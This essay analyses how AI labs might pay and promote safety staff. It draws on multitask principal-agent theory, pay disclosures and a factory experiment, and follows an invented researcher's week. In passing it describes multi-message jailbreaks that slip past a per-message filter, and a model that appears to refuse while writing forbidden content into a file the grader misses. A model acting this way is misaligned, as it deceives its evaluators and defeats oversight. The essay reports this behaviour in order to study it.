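# Designing pay and promotion for safety work inside AI labs

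## What safety work in AI labs is and how it is paid

Safety work is the work of finding, measuring and reducing the harm that AI models could do. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, employ people to do it. It includes research into why models misbehave, tests before a release, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and the response when something goes wrong after a release. Much of this work doesn't produce a number that a manager can track, so a lab that wants to reward safety has to decide how much, if at all, pay should depend on the numbers it does have.

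In other trades, people whose pay depends on a number tend to focus on improving that number rather than the work it is meant to measure. The same could happen in AI labs if pay for safety work is tied to a metric. How much that would matter depends first on what the job involves.

### A week in the job

Ruth is an invented researcher at an invented lab that plans to release a new model in three weeks. On Monday she runs the lab's standard test of 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A second model grades the answers. Twelve prompts succeed, and Ruth enters the 3% success rate on her team's dashboard.

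Most of the twelve spread a forbidden request over several messages, each harmless when read alone. This works because the lab's filter, a small model that screens requests before the main model answers, checks one message at a time. By Tuesday evening Ruth has retrained the filter to check whole conversations. She runs the test again, and five prompts (1.25%) succeed.

On Wednesday Ruth goes back to nine transcripts that bothered her on Monday. The grader had marked them as refusals, but in each one the model declined politely and then wrote part of the forbidden answer into a working file. The test counts these as passes. She spends a day and a half reading logs and repeating the runs with small changes. Two of the nine are caused by bugs in the test software. The other seven happen every time, with or without the new filter. She cannot explain them, and she writes two pages about what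 she found.

Then she reviews a colleague's risk report, which the lab's leaders will read before they approve the release. One reassuring paragraph is based on a test of an older version of the model, so the colleague has to rerun the test. At Friday's release meeting, Ruth asks for a two-week delay to work out what the seven transcripts mean, and she gets four days. In that meeting she acts as a risk evaluator, an employee whose findings can delay or stop the training or release of a model.

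| Task | Hours | Number it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Running the jailbreak test | 5 | Success rate of 3% |
| Fixing the filter | 12 | Success rate of 1.25% |
| Following up the odd transcripts | 13 | None |
| Reviewing the risk report | 6 | None |
| Arguing for a delay | 4 | None for Ruth; a later release date for the product team |

Ruth spends 17 of her 40 hours on measured tasks, which change a number the employer can reward, and the other 23 on unmeasured tasks, which don't. Ruth and her hours are invented, and real jobs will differ a good deal. Someone who runs evaluations all day may spend nearly all their time on measured tasks, while someone doing exploratory research may spend almost none.

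The colleague knows how good Ruth's review was, even though its quality isn't measured. It would be easy to count reviews completed per quarter, but a careless review would add as much to that count as a careful one. The delay is measured, but on somebody else's chart, where it looks like a failure.

### The parts of a pay package

Ruth's salary is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the jailbreak rate. A bonus is extra cash, usually paid once a year, which the employer sets by a formula or a manager's rating. Equity is pay in company shares or rights to them, and it has two common forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option, called the exercise price. Its value is the amount by which the market price exceeds the exercise price. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, usually a period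 of employment. Equity "vests", which means the employee comes to own it in instalments while they stay, commonly over four years in American technology companies. Someone who leaves early gives up whatever has not vested.

Technology companies sort researchers and engineers into job levels, with titles such as "senior" and, above it, "staff", and the level largely determines their salary range and the size of their share grants. To promote someone to the next level, a manager typically writes a case, which a group of senior people compares with a written description of that level. Promotion is therefore a form of subjective evaluation, in which managers or peers set pay or ratings by judgement rather than by formula. It also creates career concerns, meaning that people put effort into whatever will impress those who decide on their future jobs. Even a lab with no safety bonus can therefore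 give its staff strong reasons to prefer work that looks good in a promotion case.

### What the leading labs pay

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its pay unusually visible. That summer, the company advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Those salaries are small next to the equity. *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) takes the share counts from the final prospectus, about 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion RSUs, and values them at the offer price of $83. The pool averages $43.9 million per person across roughly 5,300 employees.

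That sum should not be read as any one employee's holding, because the prospectus gives only totals, early employees hold far more than recent ones, and the figure ignores tax and the cost of exercising the options (on average $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion altogether). The wealth also built up over several years, so dividing it by a yearly salary would be misleading. Estimates of how it is distributed come from models. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites one in which up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) repeats CNBC's count of "at least 400" for the group above $100 million.

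Employees must stay at the company to receive much of this wealth. EconoTimes notes that none of the RSUs in the pool had met their service condition on the day trading began. At $83 each, those units are worth about $85 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company's 2026 earnings.

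Daily swings in the share price matter for bonus design because they can be much larger than the bonus. Anthropic (2026) confirmed an offer price of $83.00, and the shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. An employee with RSUs worth $1 million at the offer price was therefore about $171,000 better off on paper by that evening, regardless of their work that day. That gain equals five or six months of the advertised salary, or four to five times a 10% bonus.

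Equity on this scale mostly gives a researcher a reason to stay and a stake in the company's commercial success. Unlike a bonus, it gives her little reason to choose one task over another, because one researcher among 5,300 can hardly move the share price by working harder. A risk evaluator who can hold up a release can affect the price, and so has a conflict of interest. A stake in commercial success is also narrower than the company's own purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The share price reflects the stockholders' financial interests directly, and the other two only so far as investors expect them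 to affect profits.

Anthropic pays the people at the top of the company almost equally. Its October filing states that "each co-founder is paid equal compensation", and according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), each of the seven holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025, which rose to $1.4 million in July 2026. Each also received about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million restricted stock units (RSUs) in February 2026, and another 537,000 RSUs in July. The RSUs pay out quarterly over several years, as long as the holder stays at the company. At the offer price, the 2026 RSUs alone are worth about $244 million to each sibling.

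The siblings' total pay was not quite equal in 2025. *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts it at $18 million and $16.4 million. The difference probably lies in items other than salary and share grants, but Reuters does not break it down. The filing's pay tables leave out the other five founders, and Gerut infers from their matching holdings that they were treated equally.

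Still, the awards have simple conditions, which KSL describes as remaining at the company and completing the share offering. Neither condition measures how well anyone did any part of the job, so a founder who spent a year on work nobody could measure would lose nothing by it. This protection covers only seven people, since the filing's parity rule concerns the founders. Staff below them still compete for levels and grants.

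SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, took the opposite approach before its own share offering in June 2026. It granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, and Gerut reports that both depend on the company's market value reaching set milestones. One award also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other also requires data centres in space. According to Reuters, the Mars award requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and one million people living there. If Musk meets every goal, the shares could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion.

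An outsider could check whether the Mars condition had been met, however fanciful it looks. Milestone awards need conditions that can be checked this way, and safety work rarely offers them. A lab can report no serious incidents in a year because its safeguards were good, because nobody attacked them, or because nobody noticed the incidents. A lab could make an award depend on Ruth's jailbreak rate falling below 1%, and an auditor could verify that it had, but the award would not cover the seven transcripts.

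Equity also outweighs cash at OpenAI's British subsidiary. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and total staff costs of £258 million, about £2.3 million a head. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a digest of a Guardian story, attributes £87 million of that total to salaries and £168 million to shares, so roughly two-thirds of the pay was equity. The average cost per head had about doubled from £1.1 million the year before.

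There is less public evidence about pay at Meta. IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Guardian story, briefly mentions talk of multi-year offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars during the 2025 contest for researchers. Such offers went to a few sought-after people and are no guide to ordinary pay. Recent coverage has no comparable figures for Google DeepMind. Its parent, Alphabet, discloses the pay of its top executives, but this doesn't show what a researcher earns.

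None of these figures separates safety staff from capability staff, who work on making models stronger. IT之家 reports wide pay differences inside OpenAI's London office, with AI researchers paid the most. But that office also houses sales, marketing and government affairs, so the gap could be entirely between researchers and everyone else. It is still unclear whether a safety researcher earns less than an equally senior colleague who trains models, which is important for any scheme meant to draw people into safety work.

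### Whether any lab pays for a safety metric

No frontier lab is known to have said publicly that it ties researchers' pay or promotion to a safety metric. The reported conditions for Anthropic's executive awards concern service and the share offering, and the OpenAI accounts give pay totals but not the terms. The closest published case is probably Microsoft, which has linked part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

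This is weak evidence about what happens in private. Labs do not publish their performance reviews, and a manager at any of them may have a jailbreak rate in mind when rating someone like Ruth. Still, nobody outside the labs can observe what such a link has done to safety work, so a designer has to reason from theory and from fields such as hospitals and schools, where employers have tried tying pay to measured results, and judge how well the comparison holds.

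### What a safety bonus could do to Ruth's week

Economists call an employer a principal, who wants something done, and an employee an agent, who does it and knows more than the principal about how it is done. Ruth's lab is the principal and Ruth is the agent. The lab can see the success rate, but it cannot watch her as she reads logs, and it could not easily tell a day of careful reading from a day of idle scrolling.

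Suppose, then, that the lab offers her pay of

w = s + b × m

where w is her total pay, s a fixed salary, m the metric, and b the incentive strength: how much pay rises when the metric rises by one unit. Let m be the number of percentage points by which she brings the jailbreak rate down, and let b be $10,000. Tuesday's work took the rate from 3% to 1.25%, so it earns her $17,500. Wednesday's earns nothing. It may do worse than that. If the lab decides, on the strength of her two pages, that the seven transcripts are really failures, the count goes from five back to twelve, the rate returns to 3%, and her bonus disappears.

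The next time Ruth notices something strange on a Monday, she has a reason to leave it alone and spend Wednesday on the filter. This is called displacement, where effort moves from unmeasured to measured tasks because only the measured ones are rewarded. It can happen even if she isn't cynical, because she has only 40 hours a week and work on the filter now pays better than it did.

Motivation crowding-out is a separate effect, in which a reward weakens a person's own wish to do the work. Ruth read those logs because a model that hides its answers worried her. Once the lab starts paying by the percentage point, she may come to see the work as piecework and put less effort into it. Crowding-out could happen even in a job with only one task, such as running jailbreak tests, and it could reduce effort on the task the lab is paying for, whereas displacement normally increases that effort.

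Displacement and crowding-out need different remedies. A lab can reduce displacement by lowering b or by finding a fair way to reward the neglected tasks too. Adding more rewards may make crowding-out worse, and much depends on whether staff see the bonus as recognition or as an attempt to control them. The two effects are easy to confuse because the odd transcripts go unread in both cases, but the measured work helps to distinguish them. If Ruth's filter is improving faster than before while the unread logs pile up, displacement is the more likely explanation.

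Ruth might also respond to the bonus in two other ways. She could train the filter to recognise the 400 test prompts, which would bring the rate close to zero but leave the model about as easy to jailbreak as before. This is gaming, which means improving the metric without improving what it is supposed to measure. The bonus might also lead her to write better software for running the test, and the same software might let her get through a day and a half of log-reading in an afternoon. This is spillover, the opposite of displacement, in which effort on a measured task makes an unmeasured one easier or better. A safety bonus could cause both displacement and spillover, and whether the logs get more or less of her attention depends on which is larger.

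## Working out what a bonus will displace

Before a lab offers Ruth a bonus for lowering the jailbreak rate, it would like to know how many fewer transcripts she will read. Economists still approach this kind of question with the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why many employees earned a fixed wage, when theories of pay at the time implied that employers should reward almost any output they could measure well. Their explanation was that a bonus makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from duties it doesn't reward. One of their examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model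 to AI systems that score well on their evaluations without doing what their designers wanted.

### The model

Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for any number of tasks, but two are enough for Ruth. Let e₁ be her effort on the measured task (improving the filter) and e₂ her effort on the unmeasured one (reading odd transcripts). A unit of the first is worth v₁ to the lab and a unit of the second is worth v₂. Effort also costs Ruth something, in tiredness and in whatever else she could have done with the time. A simple version of that cost is

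cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of work on a task harder than the one before. The number k measures how strongly the two tasks compete. If k is zero, work on the filter doesn't make the transcripts harder to read. If k is positive, each unit of filter work makes the next unit of transcript work harder, perhaps because both need the same fresh morning hours. At k = 1, the overall difficulty depends only on the total amount of work, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. If k is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, an effect called spillover.

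Ruth also has her own reasons to do both tasks. Let m₁ and m₂ be the satisfaction she gets from a unit of each (m here stands for motivation, not the metric in her bonus formula). Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in a one-task job, the work a person would do without a bonus usually makes no difference to the best contract. With several tasks it can make a large difference, because a bonus for one task may displace the work she would have done on another without a bonus.

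Her pay is again a salary plus a bonus, written a + b·x. The metric x equals e₁ plus random noise with variance σ². If r is her dislike of risk, she would give up ½·r·b²·σ² in pay to receive a fixed sum instead of the uncertain bonus.

Ruth adds effort to each task until the last unit costs her exactly what it brings her. For the filter, a unit brings b + m₁. For the transcripts it brings only m₂. That gives two conditions:

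b + m₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

m₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving them together gives her effort on each task:

e₁ = (b + m₁ − k·m₂) / (1 − k²)

e₂ = (m₂ − k·(b + m₁)) / (1 − k²)

Raising b by one unit therefore increases measured effort by 1/(1 − k²) and reduces unmeasured effort by k/(1 − k²). The lab loses k units of unmeasured effort for every unit of measured effort it gains.

What should the lab do about it? The salary a only moves money from the lab to Ruth, so the best contract for the two of them together is the one with the largest total surplus: the value of the output, plus Ruth's satisfaction, minus the cost of her effort and the cost of risk. A small increase in b changes that surplus at the rate

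(v₁ − k·v₂ − b) / (1 − k²) − r·σ²·b

The first part contains the value gained on the filter, less the value lost on the transcripts. The −b is there because the bonus has already pushed Ruth to the point where one more unit of filter work costs her b more than the satisfaction she gets from it. The last part is the extra cost of risk. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the best incentive strength:

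b = (v₁ − k·v₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − k²))

This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for one measured and one unmeasured task, with the simple cost function substituted in. The numerator is the value of a unit of measured effort minus the value of what it displaces. If that difference is small, the bonus should be small, no matter how good the metric is.

Neither m₁ nor m₂ appears in the result, so Ruth's motivation doesn't change the rate at which the bonus displaces unmeasured work. It does determine how much of that work there is to lose. The result holds only while both efforts are positive. When k is positive, Ruth stops reading transcripts once b reaches m₂/k − m₁. A larger bonus has nothing left to displace, so the formula no longer applies.

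### A worked example

Suppose Ruth cares equally about the two tasks (m₁ = m₂ = 1), the tasks compete moderately (k = 0.5), and a unit of transcript work is worth twice as much to the lab as a unit of filter work (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 2). The table leaves out the cost of risk, as if the metric had no noise.

| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effort | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Unmeasured effort | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
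| Value of output to the lab | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ruth's satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Cost of her effort | 0.67 | 1.17 | 2.00 |
| Total surplus | 2.67 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

With a bonus of 0.5, measured effort doubles and unmeasured effort halves. The lab's output is worth exactly what it was before, although a manager who looked only at the dashboard would think the scheme was a success. Ruth is working harder to produce that output, so total surplus falls from 2.67 to 2.50, and any noise in the metric would lower it further.

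The best bonus here is zero (1 − 0.5 × 2), because an extra unit of filter work is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of transcript work, and that half unit is also worth 1. A more accurate metric wouldn't help, since the example already assumes a perfect one. If the lab could observe and direct everything Ruth did, it would leave her filter work at 0.67 and raise her transcript work to 2.67, for a surplus of 4.67. A filter bonus would instead raise her filter work and reduce her transcript work.

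If transcript work were worth 3 instead of 2, the formula would give a rate of −0.5, a fine for improving the filter. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a negative rate fails if the employee can lower the measured result without effort. Ruth could do that by leaving the filter off, so the rate would still be zero in practice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more extreme result when the tasks are perfect substitutes. Their example is a home-remodelling contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose care and courtesy are not, and whose work is worthless to the homeowner without some of that care. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality then moves all of the contractor's attention to finishing on time. The best contract is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why penalties for lateness are common in commercial construction and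 rare in home remodelling. In their account, commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can safely pay for speed. This interpretation fits the model well, but they do not test it.

### When the tasks help each other

The advice reverses when k is negative. If k is −0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, work on the filter makes the transcripts easier to read, perhaps because Ruth has to write better software for both. Without a bonus, she puts 2.00 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.5 raises measured effort to 2.67 and unmeasured effort to 2.33. With a noiseless metric, the best bonus is now 2, twice the value of the measured work, because each extra unit of filter work leads Ruth to do half a unit more transcript work.

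So depending on k, a lab should pay either no bonus or a large one, even if its metric and its view of what each task is worth stay the same. For safety work, k could plausibly have either sign, and studies of teachers have found cases where rewarding one kind of teaching did no harm to the rest. A designer who assumes that every bonus displaces good work could reject a useful one.

### Noisy metrics and misdirected ones

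A metric can be bad in two quite different ways. It may be noisy, so that luck moves it as much as effort does. Or it may be misdirected, meaning that it responds to a different mix of work from the one the employer values. Baker in 1992, and Feltham and Xie in 1994, developed the economics of misdirected metrics, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows how the two faults combine. If the tasks don't interact, then

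surplus from the metric = best possible surplus × congruity × precision

Congruity compares the values of the two tasks, here (1, 2), with the metric's response to each task, here (1, 0) because transcript work doesn't affect the jailbreak rate. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the jailbreak rate it is 1²/(5 × 1), or 0.2. When people also do some work for its own sake, as Ruth does, congruity is the share of the possible improvement over a fixed salary that a noiseless version of the metric could deliver.

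Precision falls as a metric gets noisier. It equals 1/(1 + r·σ²/L), where L is the sum of the squared responses (1 for the jailbreak rate). A metric that rose equally with both kinds of work would have a congruity of 0.9, so it could be the better choice even if it were very noisy. It would do worse than a perfectly precise jailbreak rate only if r·σ² exceeded 7.

The two faults also need different fixes. Running 4,000 prompts instead of 400 would cut the sampling error in Ruth's success rate by about two-thirds, but it would not correct the grading of the seven transcripts, because the grader would mark the same behaviour as a refusal in a test of any size.

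A bonus misdirects effort more when tasks compete with each other. *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006) proves that, among equally noisy metrics, the one that matches the employer's goal is reliably the best only if the tasks are equally difficult and don't interact. Budde extends the congruity measure to tasks that interact, and the last column below shows the result for the jailbreak rate.

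| k | Best bonus, no noise | Best bonus, r·σ² = 1 | Share of possible improvement, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (tasks help each other) | 2.00 | 1.14 | 57% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Budde gives an example in which the employer cares about only one task. One metric tracks exactly that task, while a second, with the same ratio of signal to noise, also counts a task the employer doesn't care about. If the two tasks help each other and the employee dislikes risk enough, the employer does better with the second metric, because effort on either task makes the other easier and the second metric draws out more effort for the risk it imposes on the employee. A lab therefore can't choose between metrics only by how closely they match its goal.

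Some employers do seem to think along these lines. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), which uses data on the incentive contracts of car dealership managers, reports that firms tend to base the main bonus on the best metric they have, judged by its risk, distortion and openness to manipulation. They appear to use other metrics to balance the incentives across tasks. The evidence on noise alone is weaker. If employees dislike risk, incentive pay should be lower where results are more uncertain, but Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, argues that research has not reliably confirmed this. The bottom of the formula therefore deserves less trust than the top, and a lab's time is probably better spent estimating k and v₂ than estimating how much Ruth dislikes risk.

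### Splitting the job

If two tasks compete for one person's effort, a lab could give them to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, two people should never share responsibility for a task. One person should take all the tasks that are hard to measure, and the other should take all the tasks that are easy to measure. The person with the easily measured tasks then gets the stronger bonus and is expected to work harder. This is true even when the two people are identical to begin with.

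But their proof treats all tasks as perfect substitutes, which is k = 1 in Ruth's model, and the answer can change at lower values of k. Suppose two people have Ruth's preferences and the same values as before. If they specialize, the one on the filter gets the best possible bonus (b = 1) and produces a surplus of 2.0. The one on the transcripts gets no bonus, works from interest alone, and produces 2.5, so their total is at most 4.5. If both do both tasks without a bonus, they produce a total of 8/(1 + k), which is 5.33 when k = 0.5. Splitting the job produces a larger surplus only when k is above about 0.78, or above about 0.88 if the metric is noisy enough that r·σ² = 1.

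The generalists do well because each finds some of both tasks worth doing for its own sake, and because the first hour on a task is less tiring than the tenth. A specialist gets these benefits from only one task. The comparison also assumes that the lab needs both tasks done. On these numbers alone, putting both specialists on the transcripts would be even better, with a surplus of 5.0, but a filter would be worth more than 1 to a lab that had none.

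Another reason to be careful about splitting Ruth's job is that she noticed the odd transcripts because she was running the standard test. A colleague paid for the success rate might never have passed them on. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, and they give quality and quantity in production as an example of two that can't always be separated. The same seems true of running a test and noticing problems in its results. Separating the filter work from the review of risk reports would probably be easier.

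A lab can also protect unmeasured work without moving it to someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the alternatives less attractive. Nobody can pay for transcript reading by the unit, so the lab has to make the alternatives less attractive. It can lower b, or it can set a rule, such as a day each week when the safety team does no work on the standard test. In their analysis, rules restricting other activities make the most sense where performance is hardest to measure.

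Ownership can have a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Their explanation is that franchisees own the long-term value of the business and so have a reason to look after it, while salaried managers don't. A researcher in a lab is much more like the manager, since her work hardly affects the value of her shares.

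### Choosing who does the job

Some economists suggest choosing people who care strongly about the work a bonus would displace. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study a manager who divides a fixed budget between an activity that is easy to measure ("profits") and one that is hard to measure ("impact"). The manager knows better than the board which activity would use the money more productively. Strong pay for profits gets the manager to act on that knowledge, but it also draws too much of the budget towards profits. They find that the board can do best by appointing someone who cares about impact more than the board itself does. The manager's bias then offsets the pull of the bonus, so the board can keep the bonus strong.

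At an AI lab, this would mean hiring a chief executive who is more worried about safety than the directors are, and then paying that person well for revenue. That sounds perverse, and earlier theories suggest the opposite. As Chaigneau and colleagues explain, Bénabou and Tirole found in 2016 that people who care more about the unpaid task choose weaker bonuses, and Prendergast found in 2008 that an employee's bias reduces the need for incentives. The findings differ mostly because the models describe different kinds of work. Chaigneau and colleagues model a leader who makes one decision about resources that nobody else can make, while the others model people choosing how hard to work.

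Ruth is in the second position. In her model, a higher m₂ leaves the best bonus unchanged but gives the lab more room for error. Raising m₂ from 1 to 2 raises the bonus at which transcript reading stops from 1 to 3. The argument for a biased chief executive also holds only if the board can tell real concern from a good interview, and if that concern lasts through years of large payments for something else. Chaigneau and colleagues offer a theory but don't test either condition, and they find that too strong a bias destroys value.

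### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

The model is hard to test in most workplaces, because if researchers can observe the unmeasured task, the employer usually can too. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, got around this by inspecting goods in secret. Between 2009 and 2012 they ran nine experimental sessions at five firms in Fujian, China, with 126 workers doing simple jobs such as packing clocks or fitting parts into clock modules. The firms counted each worker's output, but they checked the quality of at most 5% of units and kept no record of who had made them, so careless workers were unlikely to be penalised.

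A session typically lasted three days. After a first day of normal work, half of the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard, and on the third day the groups swapped. The bonus was generous. In one session, workers earned an average of 25 yuan from it on top of a daily wage of 60 to 65 yuan. Inspectors checked every unit out of the workers' sight and recorded each person's defects hour by hour.

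The bonus raised output by 16.2% compared with the encouraging letter alone. It also raised the defect rate, by 72.4% on the researchers' main estimate. That estimate uses logarithms, and because about a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, the researchers first had to add a tiny number to every record. They report that the size of this number makes no difference to their findings. The plain averages show a smaller increase of a third, from about 12 defects per thousand possible ones with the letter to 16 with the bonus, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

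Nearly all of the effect came from workers whose ordinary pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit, raised their output by only 3.7%, with no clear change in quality. The 2018 journal version of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* also reports a statistically significant trade-off only for the flat-wage group. The researchers suspect that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. But the two groups worked in different factories on different products, so something other than how they were paid could explain the difference.

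Salaried researchers look more like the flat-wage group, which is a reason for caution at any lab introducing its first safety bonus. They resemble that group less if promotion already works as a hidden bonus for measured results, because some of the displacement will then have happened before the safety bonus begins.

Even with the extra defects, the bonus increased the number of good units the factories produced, because defects were rare and the gain in quantity was large. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a clock maker. The same shift in effort could leave a safety team much worse off, since one missed warning before a release can do far more harm than one badly packed clock. The experiment is good evidence that displacement happens, but a lab can't use it to estimate how much harm displacement would do.

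The encouraging letter on its own raised output by about 9% over the first day, and the researchers found no increase in defects when they compared each worker with his or her own earlier record. Letters cost almost nothing, but the experiment lasted only days, and a researcher at an AI lab who gets one every week may stop reading them.

Hong and colleagues also review earlier studies, many of which found little or no trade-off. They think this is because managers in those studies could see the unpaid task. When two of the team ran a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on jobs where managers could observe quality, the bonus did not reduce it. In another study they describe, an economics journal paid its reviewers to submit on time. The reviewers got faster, and their advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors got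 slightly shorter. This is encouraging for labs, where much unmeasured work is visible to someone, as Ruth's review was to her colleague. Hong and colleagues recommend that employers who can't pay for a task at least try to observe it, and perhaps make the results public.

### Estimating k in a lab

Ruth's second condition can be rearranged as

e₂ = m₂ − k·e₁

An employee's unmeasured effort falls by k for each unit that her measured effort rises, whatever caused the rise. A lab can therefore estimate k without paying a bonus, by changing how much measured work it assigns. Suppose a lab gives a second test suite to a randomly chosen half of its testers. If their measured work rises by six hours a week compared with the other half, and their unmeasured transcript reading falls by three, k is about 0.5.

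Drawing lots matters because the lab could easily get k wrong if it compared Ruth's busy weeks with her quiet ones. In a week with many strange transcripts, she would read more of them and do less filter work, so the two tasks would seem to compete more than they do. In a week when she was well rested, she might do more of both, so the tasks would seem to help each other.

Hours are also a poor measure of effort. After a bonus is introduced, Ruth could spend the same 13 hours on transcripts but read them with half her attention, just as the factory workers kept packing clocks but packed them worse. A lab would need experienced people to grade a sample of the unmeasured work without knowing who was under pressure to improve the metric. The lab can measure the two tasks in different units. For example, it can count how many anomalies its staff stop explaining for each percentage point they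 take off the jailbreak rate, and multiply that by the value of explaining one.

Even a careful estimate of this kind would leave some things out. The model treats m₁ and m₂ as fixed, so it excludes motivation crowding-out, and a trial that changed only workloads would not detect it either. The effect could be large. If a bonus of 0.5 also lowered Ruth's interest in the transcripts from 1 to 0.8, her effort on them would drop to 0.07, compared with 0.33 from displacement alone. The model also excludes gaming, since the metric changes only with real work or luck. And it assumes that every unit of transcript work is equally valuable, although in practice most odd transcripts turn out to be software bugs or curiosities, and a few might be the only sign of a serious problem.

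For that reason v₂ is probably harder to pin down than k. A lab can still use the formula to find the threshold for v₂ above which a bonus does more harm than good, which is v₁/k. If k is 0.5, a bonus on the filter is a mistake once a unit of transcript work is worth more than two units of filter work. If k is 0.1, it would have to be worth more than ten. The lab's senior researchers may well be able to say whether it is, even if none of them could put a number on the value of either task.

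## Checking whether a safety metric is fit to carry pay

A lab that knows how strongly two tasks compete must still choose which metric to tie pay to. Ruth's jailbreak rate is one candidate, and managers have at least six others. Staff can easily improve any of them without making the model safer.

### The numbers a lab could reward

| Metric | What it captures | What it omits | Who usually produces it | Cheapest way to improve it |
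|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on a jailbreak set | Resistance to known attacks | New attacks, and harm the grader misses | The safety team | Train the filter on the test prompts |
| Wrongful refusals | Harmless requests that safeguards block | Harmful requests that get through | The safety or product team | Loosen the safeguards |
| Vulnerabilities found | Flaws that someone can demonstrate | How serious they are, and whether anyone fixes them | Whoever finds them | Report many trivial flaws |
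| Evaluations delivered on time | A dependable testing schedule | Whether the tests were any good | The testers and their managers | Ignore odd results |
| Incidents | Failures that someone noticed | Failures that nobody noticed | The team responsible for the system | Search less, or define "incident" narrowly |
| Papers | Research fit to publish | Confidential work and dead ends | The researchers | Split one result into several papers |
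| Outside score | Policies and practices that outsiders can see | Whatever the company keeps private | An independent body, partly from the company's own answers | Fill in surveys and sign pledges |

A lab that ties pay to either attack success or wrongful refusals should use both measures, because staff can improve one at the expense of the other. They could reduce attack success to zero by making the model refuse every request, or eliminate wrongful refusals by making it refuse nothing. Rewarding both removes that shortcut, but staff could still train the filter on both sets of test prompts.

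Vulnerability counts used to reflect scarce human skill, but that has changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across major operating systems and browsers, at costs as low as $50 a run. A bonus for each flaw would now go largely to whoever had the biggest budget for running the model. The count also leaves out the work of deciding which flaws matter and getting them fixed, which still takes judgement.

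It's good for testers to finish on time, unless a test turns up something strange. Ruth's four-day delay was probably the most useful thing she did that week, but it would have cost her a bonus for on-time evaluations.

Paper counts favour work that a lab is willing to publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes products more helpful, and none were about controlling AI systems that a developer can't trust. The mix has probably changed since then. The count also left out unpublished work, and Delaney and colleagues point out that labs have good reason to keep some of it private, because attackers could learn from it how to defeat a safeguard.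 Ruth's two pages on a model that hides its answers might well be work of that kind.

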